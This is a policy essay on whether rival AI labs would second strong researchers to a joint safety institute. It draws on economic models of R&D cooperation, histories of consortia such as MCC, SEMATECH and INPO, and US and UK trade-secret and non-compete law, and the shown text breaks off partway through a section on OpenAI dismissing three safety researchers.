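Economists have studied rivals that share research since at least the 1980s, and their models give a more favourable view of cooperation, under certain conditions. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete in the same market. Research of amount x lowers the firm's own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β, the spillover, lies between 0 and 1. The cost of research rises with the square of x. Firms that choose their research separately each do

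x = m(2 − β) / [4.5g − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

and firms that choose it together, while still competing for customers, each do

x = m(1 + β) / [4.5g − (1 + β)²]

Here m is the highest price any customer would pay minus the firms' starting unit cost, and g combines the slope of demand with the steepness of research costs. Firms do more research when deciding jointly than separately whenever 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, or β is above one half. A firm's research helps its rival through the spillover and hurts it by making the firm a tougher competitor. When β is above one half, the help outweighs the harm, and firms deciding separately do too little research because they ignore the net benefit to their rival.

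The table applies these formulas with m = 10 and g = 2.

| Arrangement | Research by each firm | Fall in each firm's unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Little sharing (β = 0.2), separate decisions | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Little sharing (β = 0.2), joint decisions | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Full sharing (β = 1), separate decisions | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Full sharing (β = 1), joint decisions | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Firms that share everything but decide separately how much research to do cut their costs slightly less than if they had shared little. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, reach the same conclusion in a related model, where a venture that pools results but lets each firm set its own effort slows technological improvement compared with independent research. A venture that also coordinates research decisions gives the best outcome for consumers and producers together in most of the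 cases they study.

An institute that publishes to all its members but lets each lab choose whom to send is close to the third row. In a 1990 erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that spillovers tend to be larger for generic research than for applied development, and that β reaches 1 when partners communicate perfectly, for example through integrated laboratories. Putting everyone in one building would therefore increase the benefit of deciding jointly on staffing, but it would also increase the temptation to hold back if labs decided separately.

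These models apply only partly to staffing, because research in them is an amount that a firm can buy, and one unit is as good as another. A venture could raise x by hiring dozens of ordinary researchers, and this would count as a success in the formulas even if none of those researchers could solve the problem. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their own analysis "very partial".

*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run joint and private research in parallel. It puts the joint share at between 20 and 80 per cent of the total and finds that the two kinds reinforce each other. A lab with enough money could expand both, but a researcher working full-time at the institute is unavailable to her own lab. She may also take its secrets with her or decide not to come back, risks the lab would avoid by contributing money instead.

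### When sending a strong researcher pays

So far, the sending lab has received only the same b as everyone else. In practice it may get something extra for sending a strong researcher. Call this extra private gain r. The lab may also value the institute's work more highly than the example assumes, by a factor k. A strong researcher brings each lab 3.8 more than an ordinary one and costs 9 more to release, so the lab should send the strong one if

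3.8k + r > 9

| How much more the lab values the institute's work (k) | Private gain needed (r) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 2.4 | none |

When k is just above 2, a lab gains more from sending a strong researcher than it loses by sending her, but it does better still by sending an ordinary one. A lab may therefore keep its best people back even if it is persuaded that joint safety work is worth the release cost.

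Learning from partners is probably the most important private gain. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm can recognize and use outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. A strong researcher will see which of a rival's half-finished ideas matter, and she knows her own lab's problems well enough to see where those ideas would help. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) showed that spillovers, the knowledge that leaks between firms, can lead firms to do more research rather than less if they need research of their own to learn from others. In data covering up to 1,719 lines of business, research spending rose with spillovers in chemicals and electrical equipment, although the result fell just short of significance under one statistical method, and they caution that it isn't a direct test of their model.

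If the release cost of 10 stands for the $63 million in the earlier example of Ines, the required gain of 5.2 is about $33 million. With a prize of $100 billion, she would need to bring back something that raised her lab's chance of leading by 0.033 percentage points. That seems possible for someone who spends two years beside the best researchers at two rival labs. But if she learns about training models from them, their employers will count that leak in their own release costs and try to prevent it. They would welcome her learning about safety, but if the institute publishes its findings, her lab can read them without sending her.

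Cohen and Levinthal observe that in fast-changing fields a single go-between may be a poor link to the outside, and that a firm does better to expose a fairly broad range of its people to it. Those who stay behind also need enough background to understand what the go-between tells them. So their work doesn't clearly favour sending one star, either. A lab might learn more by sending four good researchers for six months each than by sending its best for two years, particularly if its best researcher is the one who would have known how to use the results at home.

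A strong researcher can also steer the agenda. If she persuades the institute to work on the kind of model her employer builds, the results will be more useful to her lab than to its partners. This advantage shrinks when every lab sends someone equally persuasive. A lab that lends a well-known scientist may also impress regulators and recruits, even if other labs do the same. But they have to recognize the scientist's name, so this benefit is largest for researchers whose ability is already widely known.

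The labs' shared interest in preventing accidents raises k. A lab that expected a rival's accident to bring it customers would have a lower k.

Not all the labs need to reach the threshold. If one lab valued the institute's work at three times the original figures, it would gain 5 by sending a strong researcher and only 2.6 by sending an ordinary one. It would send the strong one without any promise from the others, who would benefit without giving anything in return. *Complementary Resources and Cooperative Research*, a model of joint ventures among competitors, suggests that such a lab is likely to be large, because large firms are better placed to profit from the results. It also finds that firms prefer small partners to limit how much they share, which is less encouraging for an alliance of three labs of similar strength.

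The order in which labs commit also matters. In Varian's model, a keen party that moves first may decline to contribute because it expects a less keen one to step in and contribute a smaller amount. Effort is highest when the least keen party moves first. On this view, a recruiter for a joint institute would do well to get an answer from the most reluctant lab before approaching the most enthusiastic one.

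### Best single efforts and weakest links

The incentives change again if the researchers' contributions don't simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the ordinary case, where contributions do add up, with two others. Under a best-shot rule, the group gets the benefit of the largest single contribution, as when many people look for the same cure. Under a weakest-link rule, it gets only as much as the smallest contribution allows, as when each person maintains one section of a dyke. He found that undersupply of the public good is a milder problem under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, and a worse one under the best-shot rule.

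Suppose the institute's work is worth 15 to each of the three labs if it succeeds and 3.6 if it does not. A lab still loses 10 by releasing its strongest researchers and 1 by releasing weaker staff.

If one strong researcher is enough for success, a lab that sends one gets 5. A lab that sends an ordinary researcher gets 14 if another lab sends a strong one, and 2.6 if none does. It should therefore send an ordinary researcher if it thinks the chance of another lab sending a strong one is above 21 per cent. If all three labs reasoned this way without talking to one another, and each chose at random with the odds that left the others indifferent between the two options, then about 70 per cent of the time no lab would send a strong researcher. Talking would help, but each lab would still argue that another should send its strong researcher.

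If success needs a strong researcher from every lab, a lab no longer gains by holding back when the others have sent theirs, because it gets 5 by sending a strong researcher and 2.6 by sending an ordinary one. All three sending strong researchers is now a stable outcome, and so is all three sending ordinary ones. A lab that sends its best while a partner does not gets −6.4, so it needs to be at least 79 per cent sure that both partners will send strong researchers too. Hidden quality is especially harmful here, since a lab may never be that sure about people it can't judge. Barbieri and Malueg find in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* that when members know only their own costs of contributing, even the best weakest-link outcome is inefficient.

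In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute one after another under all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. When participants had to choose at the same time, they still cooperated to some extent, according to the version published in 1989. Taking turns lets people see what others have done before they commit. Labs could do the same by naming their researchers one at a time, if partners can judge how strong those researchers are.

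Much safety research looks like a best-shot problem. A new interpretability method has to be invented only once, and every lab can use it after publication. Labs therefore have the most reason to wait for someone else to do the open-ended search for new ideas, where exceptional people probably matter most.

Other projects need something from each lab. For example, Korbak and colleagues left open the question of which training pressures make a model's written reasoning less honest. To answer it, researchers would want to compare how several labs train their models, and the comparison fails for everyone if one lab sends someone who doesn't know the details. Starting a shared effort with questions like this would give each lab a reason to send someone who does, although these people also have the most secrets to protect.

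## Whom rival firms sent to earlier research consortia

In 1982 a group of American computer and chip companies founded a joint laboratory, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), hoping to counter Japan's plan to dominate computing. Each member was to choose the researchers it sent, and every member that paid for a programme would receive its results. This arrangement resembles the three-lab example, in which each lab does best by sending ordinary staff. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* counts ten founders, including Advanced Micro Devices, Motorola and Digital Equipment, while newspapers of the time counted twelve.

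### The nominees MCC turned down

MCC's first head was Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA. He saw a "mismatch" between the members' candidates and the staff he needed, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US firms see competitive edge in `co-op' approach to costly R&D*, and he dropped the plan to let members choose the staff. He told Bivens (1985), a reporter for the Philadelphia Inquirer, "There is always a tendency to send who's available, not who's best." He also said that some firms had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money not to join.

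Inman was defending his decision to hire outsiders, so he had a reason to play down what the members had offered. *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998) quotes a colleague who partly supports him, George Black, MCC's first head of human resources. The quotation comes from David Gibson and Everett Rogers's history of the consortium. Black recalled that MCC interviewed candidates nominated by members but did not find enough good people to fill all the programme director posts. He called the search outside the members "modest" at first. Both men worked for MCC, and the companies that nominated candidates might have given a different account.

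Most of MCC's research staff in 1985 and 1986 came from outside its member companies. In February 1985, outsiders made up about 60 per cent of its 188 researchers and six of its seven project directors. By September, they made up about 65 per cent of a research staff of 261. Gibson and Rogers put the members' share at about 15 per cent in 1986, with 20 per cent from universities and government laboratories and the rest from other companies. The sources don't explain why that share is so much lower than the roughly 35 per cent implied by the September figure.

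One would expect this if members had offered weak candidates, but it does not prove that they did. Inman may also have preferred outsiders as directors because they owed nothing to any one member. In 1986, 46 per cent of MCC's scientists had doctorates and an average of 15 years' research experience, but that figure mixes nominees with outside hires, so it can't be used to tell which group was better.

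Cassiman notes that people in microelectronics knew who the top researchers in each area were, and MCC interviewed its candidates, so difficulty judging researchers' quality does not seem to have been the main obstacle to getting strong ones. Partners also need the power to reject weak nominees, and Inman had that power at MCC.

### What outside hiring gained and cost

Hiring outsiders gave Inman some leverage over the member companies. Bivens reports that several companies worried about losing influence within MCC as it hired more outsiders, and that observers credited Inman with persuading members to release some of their more talented people.

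However, good outsiders make it easier for a member to hold back its best researchers. In the three-lab example, a lab needs a private gain of 5.2 before it will send a strong researcher instead of an ordinary one. If the institute refuses ordinary nominees and leaves the seat empty, the required gain falls only to 5. If it fills the seat with an equally strong outsider, the lab gets the same research without losing anyone, and the required gain rises to 10, leaving aside the outsider's pay. So replacing weak nominees with outsiders can improve an institute's staff while making the members' best people less likely to come, unless the members care a great deal about influence.

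The results were also harder to use. In 1992 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that the large share of outside staff appeared to have hindered the transfer of MCC's technology to its members. Outsiders had no former colleagues at the member companies to go back to, and knew less about the companies' products than secondees did.

Cassiman offers a more hopeful theory, in which a consortium attracts better researchers than any member could hire alone because the members free-ride on supervision. Strong researchers want to choose their own projects. Companies want to overrule them when another project would pay better, but first they must spend money finding out which project that is. Let D be what the members together would gain by overruling the researcher. Each of n members receives only D/n, so it stops spending on supervision when

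P′(x) · D/n = β

where x is the members' total supervision, P(x) is the chance that they learn enough to intervene, and β is the cost of one more unit. As n rises, total supervision falls.

A simple curve, P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), illustrates the effect, though it is not Cassiman's own. With this curve, the researcher's chance of keeping her project is nβ/D. If β/D is 0.04, her chance is 4 per cent in a single company, 12 per cent in a consortium of three and 80 per cent in one of 20, roughly MCC's size. This result favours large consortia, whereas Rasmusen and Zenger's work on incentive contracts favours small ones. An institute with only three labs would give its researchers little extra freedom this way.

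MCC's staff turnover fits the theory. Under Inman it was 3 per cent a year, compared with about 10 per cent at an average American corporation. His successor, Grant Dove, gave more influence to the managers of the members' product divisions, who wanted results within one to three years, and turnover rose to 20 per cent. In 1990 the third head, Craig Fields, began to treat each programme as a separate profit centre, and turnover reached 30 per cent.

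Cassiman concludes that the loss of autonomy drove able people away. That is plausible, but turnover tends to be low anyway in a new laboratory full of recent recruits, and MCC's members were also cutting budgets and had become less afraid of Japan. Turnover also doesn't measure how good the people who left were. The theory is about whom a consortium can hire, so it gives members no new reason to lend anyone.

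### How SEMATECH borrowed its engineers

SEMATECH, a consortium to improve computer chip manufacturing, relied much more on borrowed staff. According to *Federal Research* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, 14 companies formed it in August 1987 and, together with the Department of Defense, funded its budget of about $200 million a year. At least four of the companies (Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Motorola and Rockwell) also belonged to MCC. IBM and AT&T, which had stayed out of MCC, joined SEMATECH.

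In September 1989, 181 of SEMATECH's managers and engineers were assignees on loan from member companies, typically for two years. Each company sent between 3 and 27, roughly in line with its financial contribution. By March 1991, assignees made up about two-thirds of SEMATECH's 335 professional and technical staff, according to the National Academies.

SEMATECH and its member companies both took part in choosing the assignees. One senior assignee told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for every one it sent to SEMATECH for an interview. The company may have been looking for its best engineers or for the ones it could most easily spare, and he had an interest in describing the selection as demanding. But the figure suggests that engineers at his company wanted to go.

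SEMATECH also promised not to hire an assignee permanently unless the member agreed, which GAO describes as a way to encourage members to send highly qualified people. In the earlier example of Ines, the risk that she never returns accounts for $6 million of the $63 million cost of releasing her, so even a perfect guarantee would save her lab less than a tenth. For a researcher with no effect on the race, the same $6 million is almost half of a $13 million cost. A promise like SEMATECH's is therefore most useful for freeing people whose absence would not slow the next product. The promise also can't stop one member from hiring another member's researcher after meeting them at the consortium.

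Accounts of the assignees' quality conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) says that the members would not commit their best engineers, but names no source. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled years later that the industry had agreed, for the first time, to "put quality people into a government-industry partnership", according to the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. Intel was a member, so Moore was partly judging his own company's conduct. Both accounts can be true if the members sent good engineers but kept their very best. Real companies have this middle option, unlike the labs in the three-lab example, and it's attractive because it satisfies partners while letting a company keep its best engineers.

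SEMATECH did get first-rate leaders, though not easily. It struggled to find a chief executive until Robert Noyce took the job, "almost by default" in the newspaper's words. Noyce had co-invented the integrated circuit and founded Intel with Moore, but he no longer ran the company, so Intel could release him without losing the person in charge of its next chip. Someone in that position brings a shared effort great prestige while their company gives up fairly little. His case is therefore weak evidence of whether the members would have lent an equally gifted engineer in mid-career. Bill George's case is better evidence, because Motorola lent him to SEMATECH as chief operating officer in 1991, after he had led its memory-chip venture with Toshiba.

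A strong assignee could still contribute little. According to the National Academies, William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH after Noyce, recalled an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet". An outsider who counted assignees or checked their records would not have known about her instructions. The companies became less cautious once they found they were working on the same problems.

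### Japan's seconded researchers

SEMATECH's founders drew on a Japanese model. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba worked together on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), putting huge numbers of components on one chip. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* puts the project's cost at about 70 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion. The five companies and a government institute, the Electrotechnical Laboratory, sent researchers to a joint laboratory.

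The museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* calls the project highly successful, and many people in the industry credited it with helping to bring Japanese chip-making up to world standard. But this is only indirect evidence of how strong the joint laboratory's researchers were. The project also had three group laboratories, so its results didn't all come from the joint one. And the companies were catching up with techniques that others had already shown to be possible, which may take many competent engineers and only a few people with original ideas. If so, the project could have succeeded even if each company kept its best people in-house.

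The Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed MCC's founders, was more open-ended. It aimed to develop a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology ran it from 1982 to 1992, then spent two years spreading its software (ICOT 1995). The institute's first director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, came from the Electrotechnical Laboratory and is known for wanting young researchers. According to an unsigned online history from zsjunai, eight companies sent about 40 people on secondment, all of whom had to be under forty. The history gets Fuchi's age wrong, so its figures are only a rough guide.

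A preference for young researchers may have made the project easier to staff without lowering the quality of the staff. A young researcher usually leads fewer projects, so a company loses less while they are away. It also gains more if they return with new skills, and large Japanese firms of that period generally expected researchers to stay for their whole careers. Evan Tick, a University of Oregon computer scientist who worked alongside ICOT's staff, saw the training of a generation of computer scientists as a side effect of the project. His *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) is a first-hand account of what researchers learned there, but it doesn't show how they had ranked in their companies beforehand.

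In AI, youth is a poor sign that a lab can spare someone, as Meta's reported offer to the 24-year-old Matt Deitke suggests.

### Lending staff for nuclear safety

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has drawn on borrowed staff for much longer than any of these consortia. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. According to a description of INPO published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry recognized that any one nuclear utility's actions affect all the others. Each utility therefore had the same reason to help the others that Boeing and Airbus have to work together on aviation safety.

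The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) puts INPO's staff at 300, with about 60 more people on loan from the industry, or one in six of the total. When a team visits a utility to decide whether to accredit its training, INPO itself picks the team manager and recruits the evaluators from other utilities, according to an NRC meeting record.

People move in the other direction too. Place, an INPO executive, had held leadership roles at four nuclear stations before he joined, and while at INPO he was loaned to Xcel Energy as vice president of nuclear fleet operations. One career can't establish how good the typical loaned employee is, but Xcel evidently thought someone from INPO was good enough for a senior job.

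INPO's board also gives utilities a reason to take the loans seriously. At one point the board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. A plant manager who is reluctant to lend INPO a good shift supervisor may work for a chief executive who sits on that board.

INPO is still weak evidence about joint research, because its staff mostly evaluate plants, train people and spread good practice, which experienced operators can do well without inventing anything. Most utilities also sold electricity in their own regions, so lending an engineer did little to help a competitor. In the release-cost formula, Δp·V was close to zero, leaving only the smaller terms.

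### Why some members lent more than others

The table shows what is known about the staff at each consortium. The last column describes the evidence, because very little of it measures how good the staff were.

| Body | Members | Staff on loan | Evidence on their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI joint laboratory, 1976–80 | 5 companies and a government laboratory | Researchers sent by all six | Indirect, from the project's success |
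| ICOT, from 1982 | 8 companies, by one weak source | About 40, by the same source | One visiting researcher's praise for the training |
| MCC, from 1982 | 10 to 12 at first, later about 20 | 15 to 40 per cent of researchers | Critical recollections from two of its managers |
| SEMATECH, from 1987 | 14 companies | About two-thirds of professional staff in 1991 | Conflicting accounts |
| INPO, from 1979 | US nuclear utilities | About one in six in 2026 | One executive's career |

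These are famous cases and may not be typical. American companies had registered more than 575 consortia by the end of 1995, according to Ham, Linden and Appleyard's *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* used the contracts of such ventures and found that direct competitors in existing markets were more likely to outsource their joint research. Outsourcing lets rivals share results without lending one another staff. MCC did roughly this by hiring outsiders, so it looks more typical than SEMATECH.

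MCC and SEMATECH are the most useful consortia to compare, because they shared a country, a decade, a city, several members and an external threat. Japanese companies were taking the American chip industry's customers, and Moore recalled that Japanese plants got two to three times as many wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) out of the same equipment. Fear of Japan helped to create both consortia, but it did not stop MCC's members from offering candidates whom Inman thought too weak. A common threat raises k, the value a member places on the joint work, but it apparently did not raise k enough in MCC's case.

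Distance from products seems to have mattered more. MCC planned its projects over six to ten years and got few people from its members. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods that its members could use much sooner, and it got many. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since distant research gives rivals little to steal. But a SEMATECH member could expect an assignee to return after two years knowing how to run a production line better, and SEMATECH's plans relied on this, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989). The members were also sharing work on manufacturing, which all of them did badly. They kept their chip designs out of the consortium and continued to compete in design, where they were strong.

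If Inman and Black are right, choosing its own staff raised their standard at MCC, but most of the improvement came from outsiders. SEMATECH had less freedom than Inman because it interviewed candidates whom the members had already screened, but its assignees could take the results back to their employers.

The reward for going is the hardest of these factors to judge. SEMATECH's assignees kept their jobs, but that did not guarantee promotion, and someone who misses two years of product launches may fall behind colleagues who stayed. MCC's outside hires had no employer to return to. Lannan, in *D Mold*, reports that MCC severely restricted the exchange of information both with outsiders and internally, which must have made it harder to build a reputation by publishing. Yet 90 per cent of the researchers who received an offer after visiting MCC accepted it, and few left in the early years.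 Good funding and freedom over projects were apparently enough to attract and keep them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of these bodies could do well with capable people who were not the best in their field. An engineer who makes one production step more reliable adds to the other engineers' work, and an INPO evaluator who spots a hazard at one plant is useful whoever else is on the team. But if safety research depends on a few people having ideas that nobody else would have, a shared effort could match SEMATECH's headcount and funding and still fail. A consortium's success with good but unexceptional staff is therefore weak evidence that an AI institute could succeed with the same.

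SEMATECH's members were losing ground to the same foreign competitors, whereas the most dangerous competitors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are one another. An AI lab that lends someone to a joint institute therefore weakens itself against the other members. INPO's members had a common interest in preventing accidents, much as AI labs do, but they weren't racing to build a new kind of reactor. No consortium described here combined a shared danger of accidents with a close race among its members.

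Inman's remedy would also be harder to repeat. IBM and AT&T, two of the country's largest employers of computer researchers, did not belong to MCC, so it could try to hire many strong researchers from outside its member companies. An institute that included all three leading AI labs would have far fewer to choose from. It could replace a weak nominee for evaluation work with someone good from a university or a testing organization, but most people qualified to research how the newest models are trained would work for those three labs.

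## Secrecy law, poaching and antitrust limits on moving researchers

Researchers whom a joint institute recruits from the leading labs may bring their general skills but not their employers' trade secrets. The boundary between the two is vague enough that a cautious lawyer could object to almost any conversation about a current model.

### What a researcher may take with her

The main US federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It defines information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights and proprietary training methods easily meet this definition, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's commentary. An unpublished result or a new way of mixing training data could meet it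 too. The ability to design a clean experiment, or to see from a graph that a training run is going wrong, is general skill rather than a trade secret.

A researcher can break trade secret law without taking any files, because courts have generally protected secrets that an employee remembers as well as those she copies. Even a failed experiment can be a secret, since a rival that hears about it can avoid repeating it. A researcher who tells a colleague at the institute not to bother with an idea because her lab has already tried it may be giving away her employer's property, even though such warnings are among the most useful things colleagues tell each other in ordinary science.

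Employment contracts usually cover more than the statute does. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, describes the agreement that the company requires every employee to sign. Employees must keep secret any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, even after they leave. Departing staff must return all confidential material, delete copies from personal devices and let the company check that they have done so. xAI also claimed that nearly everything it develops is a trade secret, including weights, training data, tuning methods and "know-how".

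Courts don't always accept claims this broad. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But a researcher has to decide what to say in a meeting before a court has ruled on which parts of her contract would hold up.

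The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection would not cover an ordinary technical discussion with a colleague from a rival lab, even if both were working on safety.

### Whether an employer can block the move itself

Some employers have tried to stop a move before any secret leaks by invoking the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, the idea that an employee's new job is so similar to the old one that she can't do it without using her former employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted this argument against a manager who had left PepsiCo for Quaker, its rival in sports drinks. He knew PepsiCo's plans for the coming year, and the court upheld an order that kept him out of his new job for about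 five months.

An AI researcher who moves to a rival is at least as likely to draw on such knowledge, but California has rejected the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would give an employer a non-compete that the employee never agreed to. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also limits the doctrine elsewhere. Under the act, a federal judge can't stop someone from taking a job, and can attach conditions to the job only based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

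California also refuses to enforce nearly all non-competes, the contract terms that bar a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. Since 2024 this has applied even if the employee signed the contract in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so most of their researchers could resign and start work at a joint institute right away, as long as they didn't take the labs' secrets with them.

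That freedom does little for a researcher who wants to keep her job. On secondment or with a dual appointment, she is still the lab's employee, and a California employer may forbid its current staff to work for anyone else in the same field. That freedom may still help indirectly, because a lab that can't stop a researcher from resigning has more reason to agree to lend her.

Employees in the UK have less freedom to leave. English courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than is reasonably necessary. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had used non-competes of six months for some staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, and continued to pay them during that time. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. The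 British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but was still consulting on options for reform in late 2025.

A non-profit safety institute might not count as a competitor under such a contract, depending on the wording, but DeepMind could argue that an institute full of researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic was close enough. A year's wait would also reduce what the researcher could contribute. If half of what she knows about training goes out of date every six months, only a quarter will still be current when she arrives. That would suit DeepMind, but an institute that recruited her for her recent experience would lose most of what it wanted.

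### What the xAI lawsuits have settled

xAI's two lawsuits are the best guide so far to how American courts treat researchers who move between AI labs. In the suit against Li, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling his shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he admitted taking the material in a handwritten document while his lawyer was present. heise online's *No plausible claim* reports that xAI wants a court order against his employment at OpenAI.

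xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her.

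xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on Li. It alleged that he gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and discussed information connected to xAI's Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She wrote that a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI secrets. xAI has appealed. In the opening brief it filed in August, it argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The rulings for OpenAI do not decide the suit against Li.

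If the dismissal survives the appeal, it will reassure a joint institute more than the institute's recruits. An organization that hires people and asks about their experience is fairly safe, but an employee who takes files can face a lawsuit alone. The institute should still be careful about relying on Lin's reasoning, because her ruling concerned a job interview. Colleagues at an institute would question one another every day about work they know their employers consider confidential.

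The law also gives a lab little compensation if a secret leaks. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that Lin never reached one of the hardest questions, how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used a stolen secret. A training method doesn't leave an obvious trace in the finished model. In the earlier example, a serious leak risk added $10 million to the release cost. If the lab had a 30 per cent chance of proving its case and would then recover half its loss, that amount would fall only to $8.5 million, so a lab that reasons this way will put its effort into keeping researchers quiet.

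### An interpretability researcher on loan

Suppose Ines's lab agrees to lend her to the joint institute for two years to build its interpretability group. The table lists what she knows that would be useful there.

| What Ines knows | Why the institute needs it | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| How to find and test structures inside a model | She can train the rest of the group | Probably nobody, if it is general skill or already published |
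| The home model's weights | The group can't look inside a model without them | Her lab |
| The home model's architecture | Her tools have to fit the way the parts of the model connect | Her lab |
| Which data and training steps came before a change in behaviour | The group can test what caused the change | Her lab, and perhaps a company that supplied data in confidence |
| Which methods her team tried and abandoned | The group avoids repeating them | Her lab |

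Permission to share model architecture would probably be the hardest to get. When Anthropic agreed to give METR's evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, it excluded "model architectures" from what staff should share because of the high risk of leaks, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in Hindustan Times. A lab that won't describe its architecture to a non-profit evaluator is unlikely to let Ines describe it to researchers from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

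Ines could avoid the problem by working on a model with published weights, which everyone at the institute could examine. But if her lab's newest model has a different design, a method that works on the open model may fail on it. She might be able to find out only by testing the method at her own lab, which could then treat the results as secret too.

Without a separate agreement, Ines's lab would have a strong claim to a method she developed at the institute. Labs generally require staff to assign their inventions to the company, and she remains an employee throughout the secondment. California lets employees keep some inventions they make in their own time with their own equipment, but not those that relate to the employer's business.

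A researcher's visit to the biotechnology company Cetus in the late 1980s led to this kind of dispute. Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford University, had promised to assign his inventions to the university. He went to Cetus to learn a technique for copying DNA and signed a visitor's agreement that immediately assigned the resulting inventions to the company. He helped develop a way to measure HIV in blood, and Stanford patented it. Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights to the technology, claimed a share. A federal appeals court held that the immediate assignment to Cetus took priority over the earlier promise to Stanford, and the Supreme Court ruled for Roche in 2011. Ines could cause the same confusion by signing a standard form on her first morning at the institute.

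If a researcher makes a discovery with someone from a rival lab, both employers may own it. Under US patent law, each co-owner may use a joint invention without asking or paying the other, unless they agree otherwise. This could be helpful for a safety method, since both labs would be free to adopt it, but it would be less welcome to a lab that wanted to control a method that also made its models more capable.

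When Ines returns to her lab after two years, she may bring back a rival's secrets, such as the architecture of its model, the date of its next launch or the reason one of its training runs failed. Her lab would need to check her files, devices and accounts for anything that belongs to a partner. It can't check her memory as easily, so it would also have to compare her next project with what she saw at the institute.

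Suppose that four months after Ines returns, her lab adopts a training method much like one that a partner used in secret. The law allows this if the lab invented the method independently, but that would be hard to prove if Ines had been on the team. So the lab might keep her away from closely related work for a while. If that made her only half as useful for her first six months back, the lab would lose the equivalent of another three months of her work, adding an eighth, or about $6 million, to the $50 million race term in the earlier example. The institute and the labs could settle much of this by contract before she left, but they would have to negotiate it for each researcher and each project.

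### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni were joint first authors on the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, and Wang was a co-author. They had since joined OpenAI and continued to work with people outside it. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

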